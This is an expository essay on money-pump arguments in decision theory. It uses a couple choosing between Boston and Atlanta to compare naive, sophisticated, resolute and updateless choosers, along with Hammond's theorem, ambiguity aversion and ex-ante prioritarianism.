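For a couple that updates, this is a reversal on learning. If the offer comes, both plans lead to California and are equally good. If it doesn't, the Boston plan is better. Alice and Bob prefer the Atlanta plan now, even though they know they will find the Boston plan at least as good whatever they hear. With these utilities, the reversal occurs whenever the chance of California is above 12.5 percent and below 100 percent, not just at 80 percent.

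### Charging a couple that does not look ahead

Suppose Alice and Bob are naive choosers who update, and they hold the Boston plan. A trader offers to change their plan for a fee that lowers each person's utility by 0.002.

1. Before the news, the trader offers them the Atlanta plan. After the fee, Alice expects 0.358 and Bob expects 0.838, for a score of 0.3000. This beats 0.27, so they accept and intend to stay with Atlanta.
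2. If the job offer comes, they go to California, and the trader keeps the fee.
3. If it doesn't come, the trader offers them Boston for a second fee. Atlanta after one fee scores 0.598 × 0.198 = 0.1184, and Boston after two fees scores 0.296 × 0.496 = 0.1468. They accept again.

| World | If they refuse every trade | If they follow their preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer comes | California | California, less one fee |
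| No job offer | Boston | Boston, less two fees |

They end up where the Boston plan would have taken them, but poorer in every world. Their expected utilities fall from 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.2976 and 0.8976. A myopic couple would lose the same amount, since each trade looks good on its own.

Garrabrant's trader lets the couple choose a plan for free and charges them a penny only if the job offer doesn't come and they switch to Boston. If the offer comes, which happens 80 percent of the time, they go to California and the trader earns nothing. The couple's policy is still dominated, because choosing the Boston plan at the start would have saved them a penny if the offer didn't come and left them no worse off if it did. But to be sure of taking their money, the trader needs to charge them before the news. The pump in *On The Independence Axiom* also needs an early fee to guarantee a profit. Its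 agent pays to switch plans before a coin toss and pays to switch back if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent loses only the first fee.

### Charging a couple that does look ahead

Sophisticated choosers would refuse those trades. Alice and Bob would foresee that if they took the Atlanta plan and the job fell through, they would pay to switch back to Boston. Accepting the first trade would therefore give them the Boston plan less the fees, which scores 0.2976 × 0.8976 = 0.2671. The Boston plan without fees scores 0.27, so they would keep that plan.

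Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, describe a sequence of offers that does catch such a couple. Their article is about agents who dislike unknown odds, but this part of it applies to any sophisticated chooser with a reversal on learning. Suppose Alice and Bob start with the Atlanta plan, on which each of them owes a booking charge of 0.002 whether or not the job comes through. They know that they will face these choices:

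1. Before the news, they can pay a further 0.002 each to make the Atlanta plan final.
2. If they don't pay, they will hear whether the job offer has come. They can then exchange the Atlanta plan for the Boston plan, which has no booking charge.

They work backwards. If the job offer comes, both plans lead to California, but the Boston plan saves them the booking charge, so they will make the exchange. If it doesn't come, they will also make the exchange, because Boston scores 0.15 and Atlanta scores 0.1184 after the charge. So if they don't pay, they will end up with the Boston plan, which scores 0.27. Paying to make the Atlanta plan final scores 0.356 × 0.836 = 0.2976, so they pay. But if they had refused every offer, they would have kept the Atlanta plan at its original cost, which scores 0.3000 and leaves both partners better off in both worlds.

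The booking charge is there to break ties. Without it, the couple would be indifferent between the plans once the job offer had come, and Elga and Gustafsson want an argument that works even if an agent would be indifferent after some of the news. Alice and Bob do not need it, because in California it makes no difference which plan they hold. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a simpler scheme for preferences like theirs. They hold the Atlanta plan free of charge and can pay a fee to make it final. If they refuse and the job falls through, they can swap Atlanta for Boston. Paying a fee f each is worthwhile for them as long as

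(0.36 − f)(0.84 − f) > 0.27,

which holds up to about f = 0.0276. That is nearly half of the 0.06 that Alice gains from the Atlanta plan. Bob pays it too, although he would have done better under the Boston plan. At the highest fee, he expects about 0.81 instead of 0.90.

The fee protects the couple from their own later choice. They could get the same protection by paying the employer to delay the news until they had committed to a city, so in effect they are paying to avoid information. An expected utility maximiser that updates has no reason to do this if the information is free and has no other effects, because the policy it likes best beforehand consists of choices it will still like best after each possible piece of news. For Alice and Bob, paying is sensible if they would otherwise switch to Boston. They lose money because they rank the plans differently at different times, so better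 foresight would not help.

Critics of backward induction object that it usually requires an agent to trust its own rationality at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. An older money pump for agents with foresight, in which a trader repeats every refused offer, depends on that trust. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this requirement with the kind of scheme the dean used when he asked the academic for $20 to go away. In their scheme, every move that backward induction recommends ends the dealings, so nobody has to predict what the agent would do after an irrational move.

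The offers to Alice and Bob also have this property. Suppose refusing to pay were rational. They would then reach the later choice without having done anything irrational, so they could expect to choose rationally there too, and a couple that updates would switch to Boston. But then refusing would lead to a score of 0.27, lower than the 0.2976 from paying, so refusing is not rational.

The trader can take only a limited amount from Alice and Bob. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that an agent with circular preferences can end up paying a million dollars in a single payment, if it faces a long enough list of later offers and a difference of one cent never changes its preferences. Alice and Bob do not have circular preferences. After the news, they prefer Boston and have no reason to go back to Atlanta, so the trader needs another uncertain event that reverses their preferences to charge them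 again. How much such an agent can lose therefore depends on how strong and how frequent its reversals are.

### Why violating independence creates the opening

The reversal is not a peculiarity of one couple. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, proved that an agent satisfies independence if it keeps to its plans and judges each choice only by what is still possible. The main idea of the proof is short. Take any lotteries A, B and C, and a probability p, and compare two situations:

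- *Choosing late.* Chance gives the agent C with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, the agent chooses between A and B.
- *Choosing early.* The agent chooses between pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C before chance does anything.

If the agent reaches the late choice, C is no longer possible. An agent that judges only by what is still possible therefore just compares A with B. An agent that keeps to its plans makes the same choice late as it would have made early. An agent that does both therefore prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, as independence requires.

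Hammond divides these assumptions a little differently, and restates his version in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). "Consistency" means that the agent treats the remaining part of a decision problem as it would treat the same problem on its own. "Consequentialism" means that only the available consequences matter, not the order of the choices. "Unrestricted domain" means that the agent's rule covers every finite decision problem, so the proof can use any such problem. These three assumptions give a preference ordering that satisfies independence, and adding continuity gives expected utility.

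Alice and Bob violate independence, so they have to give up at least one of the assumptions. As naive choosers, they don't keep to their plans. As sophisticated choosers, they do what they predicted, but they get Atlanta if they choose early and Boston if they choose late. If they are updateless, they also consider outcomes that are no longer possible, and Garrabrant thinks this lets them refuse the trades.

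Hammond complains that the main alternatives to expected utility theory put people at risk of revising their plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened". But a revised plan is not yet a loss, and his theorem doesn't involve fees. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Steele (2010) criticises his argument and replaces it with a related one, in the style of a Dutch book spread over time, that she thinks serves his purpose better. The couple's fees work similarly here, turning an inconsistency into something both partners would regret by their own standards.

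Hammond also extends his result to decisions on behalf of several people. He assumes that a decision affecting only one person should depend only on that person's welfare, and that only each person's own prospects matter, not how one person's luck is correlated with another's. Given these and his earlier assumptions, a group has to maximise the expected sum of its members' welfare, measured on suitable scales, so Alice and Bob should add their utilities instead of multiplying them. Someone who thinks fairness requires them to multiply has to reject one of the assumptions, most obviously the one about judging only by what is still possible.

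Two other results from the same period come closer to showing an actual loss. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, considers agents who violate independence but satisfy certain other conditions, including a preference for better chances of better prizes. Elga and Gustafsson say he shows that such agents sometimes make a series of choices leading to a lottery they initially thought worse than something they could have guaranteed. According to an *Editors Note* in the journal that published his article, he used this to argue for keeping independence and giving up the requirement that preferences be complete. In 1989, Mark Machina showed that violating independence can lead an agent to a dominated plan. Both results concern lotteries whose probabilities are fixed from outside, and Seidenfeld's needs the strong form of backward induction that the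 couple's pump does not need.

### Allais preferences and ties

To set up the couple's pump, a trader has to know that the couple prefer Boston to Atlanta when California is ruled out. A trader who meets someone with Allais preferences may not know anything comparable. The usual choices in the Allais paradox don't reveal how the person would choose between a sure €1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of €5 million, which is the choice that remains after removing what the options share.

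*Money-Pump Arguments* has a scheme that doesn't need this information. A coin toss decides which lottery the person holds, and the trader offers a swap after either result:

| Coin | Lottery the person holds | Lottery the trader offers for a fee |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of €1 million | 10% chance of €5 million |
| Tails | 89% chance of €1 million, 10% of €5 million | €1 million for sure |

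The person wants to make the swap in both cases, since these are the usual Allais choices. But before the toss, they have a 50 percent chance of €1 million, a 5 percent chance of €5 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing, with or without the two swaps. So a naive chooser pays for a pair of swaps that leaves those chances unchanged. A sophisticated chooser sees this in advance and will pay a smaller fee before the toss to stop the trader from making the offers. They then keep lotteries they already had and could have kept for free, so the fee is a loss in every world.

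The scheme assumes that the agent reasons by backward induction, will pay something for whatever it prefers, and never prefers the same chances of the same prizes at a higher cost. Even defenders of Allais preferences should accept the last assumption. Buchak, for example, accepts a stronger principle. The scheme therefore works against a rank-dependent agent with Allais preferences if the agent updates and looks ahead.

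Some rules violate independence through a tie instead of a reversal. An agent might prefer A to B but be indifferent between them once each is mixed with C. Gustafsson handles this by attaching a cost to A, small enough that the agent still prefers A to B. If the cost also makes the mixture containing A slightly worse, the agent now prefers the mixture containing B, which gives the trader the same kind of reversal as Alice and Bob have.

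But the argument works only if the cost makes the agent rank that mixture lower, and for some agents it doesn't. The worst-case agent is indifferent between 5 and 4 once both come with a small chance of 0. Reducing the 5 to 4.9 leaves the worst result at 0, so the agent remains indifferent and there is no reversal. The argument doesn't apply to this agent, but it is hardly needed, because an agent that ignores such a cost can choose a dominated policy even without a trader.

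### Agents that dislike unknown odds

A rule related to the worst-case rule evaluates each option using the least favourable of several possible probabilities. It is one of many theories for agents who care whether they know the odds. Elga and Gustafsson argue that all such agents have preferences that reverse when they learn something, whichever formula they use, provided they can compare all their options.

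Suppose two urns contain red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and nobody knows the proportion in the second. Someone will draw one ball from each. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a ticket that pays $100 if the first ball is red to one that pays $100 if the second ball is red. It also prefers the first urn if the tickets pay on black instead. More generally, it would rather bet on a proposition with known odds than on one with unknown odds, and would rather bet against the first proposition than against the second.

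Now suppose the agent will learn whether the two balls match in colour.

- If they match, the two tickets on red pay in exactly the same cases, and so do the two tickets on black. The agent is indifferent within each pair.
- If they don't match, a ticket on red from the first urn pays exactly when a ticket on black from the second urn does, and a ticket on black from the first pays exactly when a ticket on red from the second does.

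The agent has a reversal whatever it prefers after learning that the balls don't match. If it finds red from the second urn at least as good as red from the first, the reversal is between the tickets on red, because it preferred red from the first urn at the start and doesn't prefer it after either piece of news. If it finds red from the first urn better, the reversal is between the tickets on black. When the balls don't match, red from the first urn is equivalent to black from the second, and red from the second is equivalent to black from the first. So the agent now prefers black from the second urn to black from the first, the opposite of its original preference. If the agent is indifferent after both pieces of news, a small charge on the ticket it originally preferred breaks the tie, as the booking charge did for Alice and Bob.

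The proof assumes what Elga and Gustafsson call *Learning Elimination*, which says that once an agent has learned something, its preferences depend only on what its options yield in the worlds that are still possible. In their example, a number is drawn from 1 to 500. If you learn that the winning number was 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay for those two numbers. Learning Elimination doesn't presuppose independence, which concerns preferences before the agent has learned anything. Many theories that give up independence are compatible with Learning Elimination, but an updateless agent violates it.

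The loss can be large when an agent uses the least favourable odds. Suppose the agent thinks any proportion q of red balls in the second urn is possible, and scores an option by its expected payment at the worst q. A ticket on red from the first urn scores $50. The balls match with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, so the probability that the first ball was red, given that they match, is ½q ÷ ½ = q. If the agent revises each possible probability in this way, the ticket's score drops to $0 after a match, because q could be 0. If the balls don't match, the probability becomes 1 − q, and the score also drops to $0, because q could be 1.

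A trader can exploit this by arranging to tell the agent whether the balls match and then offer it $30 for the ticket. The agent foresees that it will sell, so it would pay up to $20 beforehand to keep the ticket and hear nothing. It could instead have heard the news, refused the $30 and kept the ticket for free.

Earlier arguments against ambiguity-averse agents covered fewer of them. In 2009, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein described a naive chooser who ends up with a dominated series of choices, but they thought that a sophisticated chooser would escape. Elga and Gustafsson's scheme shows that sophistication is not a general defence. They leave out an agent that considers ambiguity only when its options are otherwise exactly balanced. Such an agent won't pay the smallest fee to avoid ambiguity, so it may behave just like an expected utility maximiser. They also admit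 that a pump alone doesn't show that ambiguity-averse agents are irrational. One would also need to show that agents with suitable other preferences are safe, and to answer those who deny that exploitability is a sign of irrationality.

### Lower expectations for everyone

Agents who use Garrabrant's rule can also harm themselves without meeting a trader. The evidence comes from ethics. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are. Its *ex-ante* version calculates each person's expected well-being, applies a function f that rises more and more slowly, and adds the results:

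f(E[v₁]) + … + f(E[vₘ]).

If f is the logarithm, this is the logarithm of the product of everyone's expectations, so it ranks options exactly as Garrabrant's rule does with equal weights.

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that this view can recommend a series of choices that lowers everyone's expectations. His example also involves two people called Alice and Bob, though they are not choosing a city. A fair coin lands, and then somebody has to choose between an equal and an unequal outcome. With numbers that fit his argument, the options are:

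| Coin | Equal outcome (Alice, Bob) | Unequal outcome (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 1 | 1.7, 0.5 |
| Tails | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.7 |

An agent that updates on the coin toss and then uses Garrabrant's rule scores the equal outcome at 1 and the unequal one at 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. It therefore chooses the equal outcome however the coin lands, so before the toss each person expects 1. If it always chose the unequal outcome, each person would expect (1.7 + 0.5)/2 = 1.1, and the policy would score 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 under the same rule, compared with 1 for always choosing the equal outcome. So by applying its rule after the toss, the agent gives both people a worse prospect and follows a lower-scoring policy.

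The rule violates a principle that Gustafsson calls *sequential ex-ante Pareto*, which rules out a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone a higher expectation. He proves that the violation can occur for any function f that rises more and more slowly, because there is always some transfer that makes one person gain more than another loses but that the rule still rejects once the coin has landed. The proof covers both naive and sophisticated choosers, since each choice is the last one and involves no remaining uncertainty. A sophisticated chooser could foresee the problem but not avoid it on its own. Before the toss, it would let somebody take up to 0.1 from each person's well-being in return for forcing it to choose the unequal outcomes.

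One could reply that the better plan isn't available, because the agent knows it won't follow that plan. Gustafsson answers that only the agent's own rule prevents it from doing so, and that rule is what we are trying to judge. One could also object that the agent can't intend to do something it knows it won't do. Gustafsson thinks it may still be able to, even if forming the intention would be irrational.

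This harm differs from paying the trader's fees because there is no world in which choosing the equal outcomes leaves both people worse off. If the coin lands heads, for example, Bob gets 1 instead of 0.5. Someone who cares mainly about equality in the final outcome can defend the equal choices, but should then include equality of outcomes in the score. Garrabrant's rule scores the two people's expectations instead.

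Doing so gives the *ex-post* version of prioritarianism, which applies f to each person's well-being in each outcome and then averages over worlds. With logarithms, the agent prefers the equal outcomes both before and after the toss, so its preference never reverses and it satisfies independence. But it turns down the higher expectations even when it can settle everything in a single choice. Philosophers have often held this against the ex-post version, and Gustafsson argues that the ex-ante version has much the same fault when choices come in sequence. Adding the two people's well-being avoids both problems, because 1.7 + 0.5 is more than 1 + 1 before and after the toss. But it also means accepting an outcome that leaves one person with 0.5 and the other with 1.7, which many people adopt prioritarianism to avoid.

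## Choosing a whole policy in advance: why the trades then fail

The traders earned their fees because Alice and Bob preferred the Atlanta plan before the news and the Boston plan after it. An updateless couple keeps the same ranking after the news, because they score whole policies by the probabilities they started with.

### Scoring every policy

Take the offers that caught the couple when they were looking ahead. They could pay to make the Atlanta plan final, or wait for the news and then swap it for the Boston plan, which had no booking charge. With the same fees as before, they have five policies:

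| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 0.3560 | 0.8360 | 0.2976 |
| Keep the Atlanta plan throughout | 0.3580 | 0.8380 | 0.3000 |
| Swap in both worlds | 0.3000 | 0.9000 | 0.2700 |
| Swap only if Bob doesn't get the job | 0.2984 | 0.8984 | 0.2681 |
| Swap only if Bob gets the job | 0.3596 | 0.8396 | 0.3019 |

The last policy ranks highest. If Bob gets the job, they swap, go to California and avoid the booking charge. If he doesn't, they go to Atlanta and pay the charge they already owed. They never pay to make the plan final, so the trader who sells that protection earns nothing.

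This policy requires them to turn down Boston when the job falls through. A couple that updates would take Boston at that point. The updateless couple compares 0.2700 for swapping in both worlds with 0.3019 for swapping only if Bob gets the job. To see how California affects this comparison, leave out the booking charge and suppose that without the job they go to a city worth a to Alice and b to Bob. Their policy then scores

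(0.24 + 0.2a)(0.8 + 0.2b) = 0.04(1.2 + a)(4 + b).

So after bad news they act as if California had already given Alice 1.2 and Bob 4. With those amounts included, Atlanta scores 1.8 × 4.2 = 7.56 and Boston scores 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75. The amounts shrink as California becomes less likely, and if its chance is below 12.5 percent, Boston scores higher.

If the updateless couple knew from the start that somebody would offer to pay them to choose Boston when the job fell through, they would still plan to accept any payment above about 0.13 each. But they wouldn't pay to protect a plan they already hold. In the simpler scheme without a booking charge, the sophisticated couple would pay up to 0.0276 each to make the Atlanta plan final. The updateless couple would refuse any positive fee f, because paying it would give them (0.36 − f)(0.84 − f), which is less than the 0.3024 they get by keeping the plan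 without paying.

They also have no reason to avoid free news. They can always ignore it and do what they would have done without it, so news can only add to the policies they choose from. Here it raises their best score from 0.3000 to 0.3019, because they can drop the booking charge once they know they are going to California.

### Paying once for a plan they did not have

In the scheme for a naive couple, the trader charges a fee to replace their Boston plan with the Atlanta plan, then offers Boston back for a second fee if Bob doesn't get the job. Refusing the first trade scores 0.2700, accepting both scores 0.2671, and accepting only the first scores 0.3000. The updateless couple therefore pays the first fee and, if Bob doesn't get the job, refuses the second trade and goes to Atlanta.

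The trader still earns one fee in every world, and could have charged up to about 0.0276 each. But this is an ordinary sale, because Alice and Bob did not hold the Atlanta plan at the start and could not have had it for free. The fee buys them nothing if they go to California, but otherwise Alice gets 0.598 instead of 0.3. In Garrabrant's version, where the couple can choose either plan for free, the trader earns nothing.

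### A proof for any rule that rewards improvements

These results don't depend on the couple's numbers. Suppose an agent has finitely many policies available, and knows all of them and what each would yield in each possible world. If it scores them all with a monotone rule, one that rewards every improvement, and carries out a policy with the highest score, it never ends up with a dominated policy.

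To prove this, let π\* be the policy the agent carries out, and suppose another available policy π dominates it. Then π does at least as well as π\* in every world and better in at least one. The rule is monotone, so S(π) > S(π\*). But the agent chose π\* because no available policy had a higher score, so no such π exists.

If the agent combines several value functions, "better" in the proof means better according to at least one of them and no worse according to the rest.

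The proof rules out paying a fee for something the agent could have kept. Refusing every offer is also a policy, and it dominates paying because it leaves the agent with the same thing in every world without the fee. The proof does not assume independence, so it covers Garrabrant's rule when all expected utilities are above zero, as well as the semideviation and rank-dependent rules.

The trades with Allais preferences need one more step. Swapping after both heads and tails leaves the person with the same *chances* of each prize, but not the same prize in each world, so refusing both swaps doesn't dominate accepting them. However, a rank-dependent rule looks only at the chances. It gives both policies the same score before fees, and a lower score to swapping once there is a fee. With the squared weights used earlier, the four policies score as follows before fees:

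| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Never swap | 0.3038 |
| Swap after heads only | 0.3020 |
| Swap after tails only | 0.3080 |
| Swap after both | 0.3038 |

If the fee is small, the agent swaps only after tails, when it gives up the gamble for a sure €1 million. It pays one fee and gets chances it prefers to its original ones. After heads, it keeps the 11 percent chance of €1 million, although it would choose the 10 percent chance of €5 million if it faced that choice alone.

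Garrabrant's rule also guarantees that the agent never chooses a policy when another available one gives everyone a higher expected utility. The same proof applies because the rule's score rises with each person's expected utility. This answers Gustafsson's coin-toss objection to ex-ante prioritarianism. The updateless agent chooses the unequal outcome after heads and after tails, even though the rule would favour equality if the agent applied it again after the toss.

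An agent can avoid dominated policies even if its probabilities are absurd or it cares only about collecting string. The proof shows that such an agent doesn't waste anything it values, but it doesn't show that the agent values the right things or judges risks well.

### What the proof relies on

The defence can fail if any of its assumptions fails. Without *monotonicity*, an agent can plan to waste something, as the agent that penalises variance does when it refuses a free lottery ticket. A score based on expectations is also unaffected by improvements in worlds to which the agent gives zero probability, so an agent that wrongly rules out a world can waste something there.

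An agent whose rule merely ignores some improvements, such as the worst-case rule, can avoid dominated policies by breaking ties for the highest score in favour of a policy that no other available policy dominates. Such a policy always exists. If a top-scoring policy is dominated, the policy that dominates it must score at least as high, so it is also top-scoring. The agent can keep switching to a dominating policy in this way, but it must eventually reach an undominated one, because each switch is an improvement and there are only finitely many policies. This tie-break doesn't help the agent that penalises variance, because some improvements lower its score.

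The agent also has to compare *all* the policies. Suppose Alice and Bob overlooked the policy of swapping only if Bob gets the job. The best of the other four policies is to keep the Atlanta plan throughout. But that policy is dominated, because they would pay a booking charge for Atlanta even if they were going to California.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows the tree of choices and chance events. An offer that nobody foresaw is not part of any policy the couple compared, so the proof doesn't show how they should respond to it.

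Finally, the agent has to stick to its policy. If Alice and Bob pay for the Atlanta plan, intending to keep it, but pay again for Boston when the job falls through, they lose as much as the naive couple. Critics of resolute choice dispute whether the couple can rationally refuse the second trade, but the proof assumes they refuse it.

Requiring a score also excludes agents with circular preferences. The academic can resolve to refuse the dean's offers, but he can't find this policy by choosing the highest score, because no score can rank his three contracts in a circle.

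### Why foresight is not enough

A sophisticated couple knows the tree, uses a monotone rule and does what it planned, but it still fails because it doesn't compare all the policies. Before choosing, it rules out every policy it predicts it would abandon. Alice and Bob predict that they would swap to Boston whatever they heard, so they rule out the three policies in which they keep the Atlanta plan in at least one world. The remaining policies are paying at once, valued at 0.2976, and swapping in both worlds, valued at 0.2700. They pay, although one of the policies they ruled out would have given them the same plan without the fee.

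Sophisticated choosers keep to their plans, as Alice and Bob did when they paid the fee, but an agent can keep to a bad plan. Kendiukhov missed this in *On The Independence Axiom* until Thornley objected.

Kendiukhov first answered Thornley with the narrower claim that sophisticated choice prevents exploitation through a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one. Even this isn't quite right, because a trader who met the couple before each of several unrelated job applications could sell them protection from their later choices every time. In his published correction, Kendiukhov stopped treating sophisticated choice as an acceptable alternative to resolute choice.

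The correction also says that the resolute chooser is immune, without listing any conditions. That claim is too strong, because a resolute agent can still use a rule that isn't monotone or overlook a better policy.

### Counting what is no longer possible

By Hammond's theorem, an agent that violates independence but keeps to its plans can't judge each choice only by what is still possible. McClennen, Machina and Garrabrant all accept this, but they give different descriptions of what the agent is doing.

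McClennen's resolute chooser refuses Boston because Boston isn't part of its plan, and it doesn't re-evaluate its options at each step. So it sometimes chooses an option that would look worse to an agent that considered only the options still open.

An agent that keeps to a plan may not need this defence. Kendiukhov calls the agent of ergodicity economics naturally resolute because it chooses a strategy for the whole growth of its wealth and sticks to it. A commenter replied that an expected utility maximiser also sticks to its original plan. To show that the agent also considers outcomes that are no longer possible, Kendiukhov would have to find a point where it would choose differently if it evaluated its remaining options afresh, but follows the plan anyway. Alice and Bob reach such a point when the job falls through. Someone judging another agent can look for such a point too.

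*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) uses the example of a mother with one indivisible treat and two children to defend agents that violate independence. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either. She tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son argues that she should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

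The earlier coin toss example for Garrabrant's rule fits this story. Suppose the treat gives the child who gets it a utility of 9 and leaves the other with 1. Under that rule, giving it to either child scores 3, and tossing for it scores 5. A myopic mother who updated on each result would have the same reason to toss again. If a trader charged each child 0.1 for every further toss, she would pay each time, since 4.9 is more than 3. After ten further tosses, the fees would have reduced the utility of the child without the treat to 0.

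A mother who scores whole policies stops after the first toss. If she agreed to one more toss only when her son lost, he would have a three-in-four chance of winning. The children's expected utilities would be 3 and 7, for a score of √21, or about 4.58, so granting his request would make the procedure less fair.

Machina argues that the risk the son ran is gone because he has already borne it, but that it is still relevant to what the mother should do next. On this view, her preference after the toss depends on the chance her son had before it. She now prefers to give her daughter the treat, so she isn't overriding a wish to toss again.

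Garrabrant describes Alice and Bob similarly. One reader asked whether the couple accept a choice they dislike only because they can see that a trader is about to exploit them. Garrabrant answered that they prefer Atlanta because it is fair, not because they fear exploitation. The trader fails because the couple already have a reason to refuse, whether or not anyone is trying to take their money.

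Unlike the mother, they don't need to have carried out any procedure beforehand. But if they work out their plan only after the bad news, they have to decide what to assume about their own choices in worlds that didn't occur. Wakker (1999), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, counts both McClennen and Machina as advocates of resolute choice. But he says that the usual way of applying their principles, which he calls committed updating, treats some of the agent's choices as fixed. He proposes an alternative, strategic updating, that also keeps the agent consistent over time.

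An agent can safely treat its choices in other worlds as fixed if they come from the best overall policy, but this assumption can mislead an agent that never made a plan. In a modified version of Gustafsson's coin example, the unequal outcome gives one person 1.6 instead of 1.7, and the other still 0.5. Suppose the coin has landed heads and the agent assumes it would have chosen equality after tails. Choosing inequality now would give the two people expected utilities of 1.3 and 0.75, which score 0.975. Equality scores 1, so the agent chooses it. But choosing inequality after both results would have given each person an expected utility of 1.05, for a score of about 1.10. The agent finds this policy only if it considers changing both choices together.

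### Updating rules that agree with the plan

Economists have worked out what an agent's later preferences must be for it to keep to its plans. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) studied agents that consider several possible probabilities and score each option by the least favourable one. They describe their rules for updating preferences as the first to allow typical choices under unknown odds while keeping the agent to its plans after any news it had thought possible.

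In their example, an urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on black than on red. But if both bets also pay out on yellow, most people prefer the bet on red, because they know 80 balls are red or yellow. Suppose they will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow before choosing between black and red. If it isn't, they face the same choice whether or not the bets also pay out on yellow. Someone who judges only by what is still possible then has to choose the same colour in both cases, and so breaks their original plan in one of them.

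Hanany and Klibanoff give the agent a range of probabilities for red from 1/4 to 5/12. If the agent revises all of them after learning that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black is between 4/9 and 4/7. A bet on black is then worth 4/9 at worst and a bet on red 3/7, so it bets on black in both problems.

In their solution, the agent discards some of the probabilities, depending on which bet it had planned. If it planned to bet on black, it keeps only probabilities of black from 1/2 to 4/7. Black is then worth 1/2 at worst, and red is still worth 3/7. If it planned to bet on red, it keeps only probabilities of black from 4/9 to 1/2, so red is worth 1/2 at worst and black 4/9. In both problems, the agent now prefers the bet it planned to make.

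An agent that used a probability of 1/2 in both problems would be indifferent and could follow either plan, but Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third bet. It pays 19/36 on either black or red, and in the second problem, where the other bets pay 1 on yellow, it does too. The agent still plans to choose black in the first problem, where the new bet scores about 0.31 against 0.33, and red in the second, where it scores about 0.65 against 0.67. But once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the new bet is worth 19/36 for certain, which is more than black or red would be worth at a probability of 1/2. To keep to its plans, the agent has to put the probability of black at 19/36 or more in the first problem and at 17/36 or less in the second. So it must respond to the same news with different beliefs, depending on its plan and the options it had.

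That requirement is strange if beliefs are supposed to reflect only the evidence, but it is easier to accept if we read the revised probabilities as representing the agent's choices. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their approach as in the spirit of McClennen and Machina, who also let earlier choices influence later ones.

In a second paper, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2008), they extended the method to a much wider class of agents that dislike unknown odds. They argue that an agent choosing an updating rule in advance would want one of theirs, because no other rule gives it a better result by its original standards. As with the updateless couple, which does better than the sophisticated one, this is because the agent's later preferences no longer stop it from carrying out its best plan.

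The paper also discusses an older rule, from Machina and the economist David Schmeidler, that is closer to what Alice and Bob do. The agent keeps its original scoring formula and holds fixed the part of the plan it can no longer reach. For Alice and Bob, this produces the credits of 1.2 and 4 from California. Hanany and Klibanoff's own rules give no weight to events that didn't happen. A similar rule for them would drop the credits and increase Alice's weight. If the exponents in Garrabrant's formula are w for Alice and 1 − w for Bob, Atlanta beats Boston whenever w is above about 0.57.

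Hanany and Klibanoff prefer rules of this kind because the agent's preferences keep the same mathematical form after the news. The difference doesn't matter to a trader, because the couple refuses to pay for Boston under either rule.

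## Objections to keeping the policy, and the replies

The proof that Alice and Bob never end up with a dominated policy assumes that they turn down Boston when the job falls through. Whether they are psychologically able to do that is a separate question from whether it would be rational. A critic who shows that it would be irrational still has to explain why being exploitable is a sign of irrationality at all. People arguing about resolute choice often conflate these questions.

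### Acting against a preference, or changing it

Suppose the couple hold the Atlanta plan for free and intend to keep it. The job falls through, and a trader offers to swap their Atlanta plan for the Boston one. If they now ignore California, Boston scores 0.15 and Atlanta 0.12, so it is unclear why they would refuse.

In the "Against Resolute Choice" section of *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers six accounts of how a resolute agent might refuse, and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. Thornley condenses the discussion into a dilemma in his comments on *On The Independence Axiom*: either the agent acts against its own preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or it changes its preferences, which doesn't defend its original ones.

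Alice and Bob still prefer Boston but choose Atlanta because that was the plan. Gustafsson objects that their preferences should already reflect everything they care about, so if they prefer Boston all things considered, nothing is left to count in favour of Atlanta. The philosopher David Gauthier thought there was still a reason to follow the plan, because doing so can leave an agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This seems true of Alice and Bob. Without their resolve, they would have paid the trader beforehand to make Atlanta final, and they would now be going to Atlanta without the money. Gustafsson answers, as Michael Bratman did before him, that such a comparison is a reason to adopt a plan but not to carry it out. Once the job has fallen through, the couple can have Boston, which they prefer to Atlanta whether or not they have paid a fee.

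The couple might instead stop preferring Boston once they have made their plan. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes McClennen's resolute chooser as an agent whose commitment changes its view of which option is better, so it isn't tempted to deviate. Gustafsson replies that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because if the couple have to give up a preference to escape the trader, there was something wrong with the preference.

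He adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option that may have a price. Suppose it costs each partner 0.01 to talk themselves out of wanting Boston, while the trader charges each of them 0.002 to make Atlanta final. Changing their preferences scores 0.35 × 0.83 = 0.2905, and paying the trader scores 0.3000, so they pay the trader. Gustafsson makes the same objection to agents that protect themselves by becoming unable to deviate. Odysseus, for example, needed a rope to sail past the Sirens tied to the mast, which is a different option from sailing past them untied.

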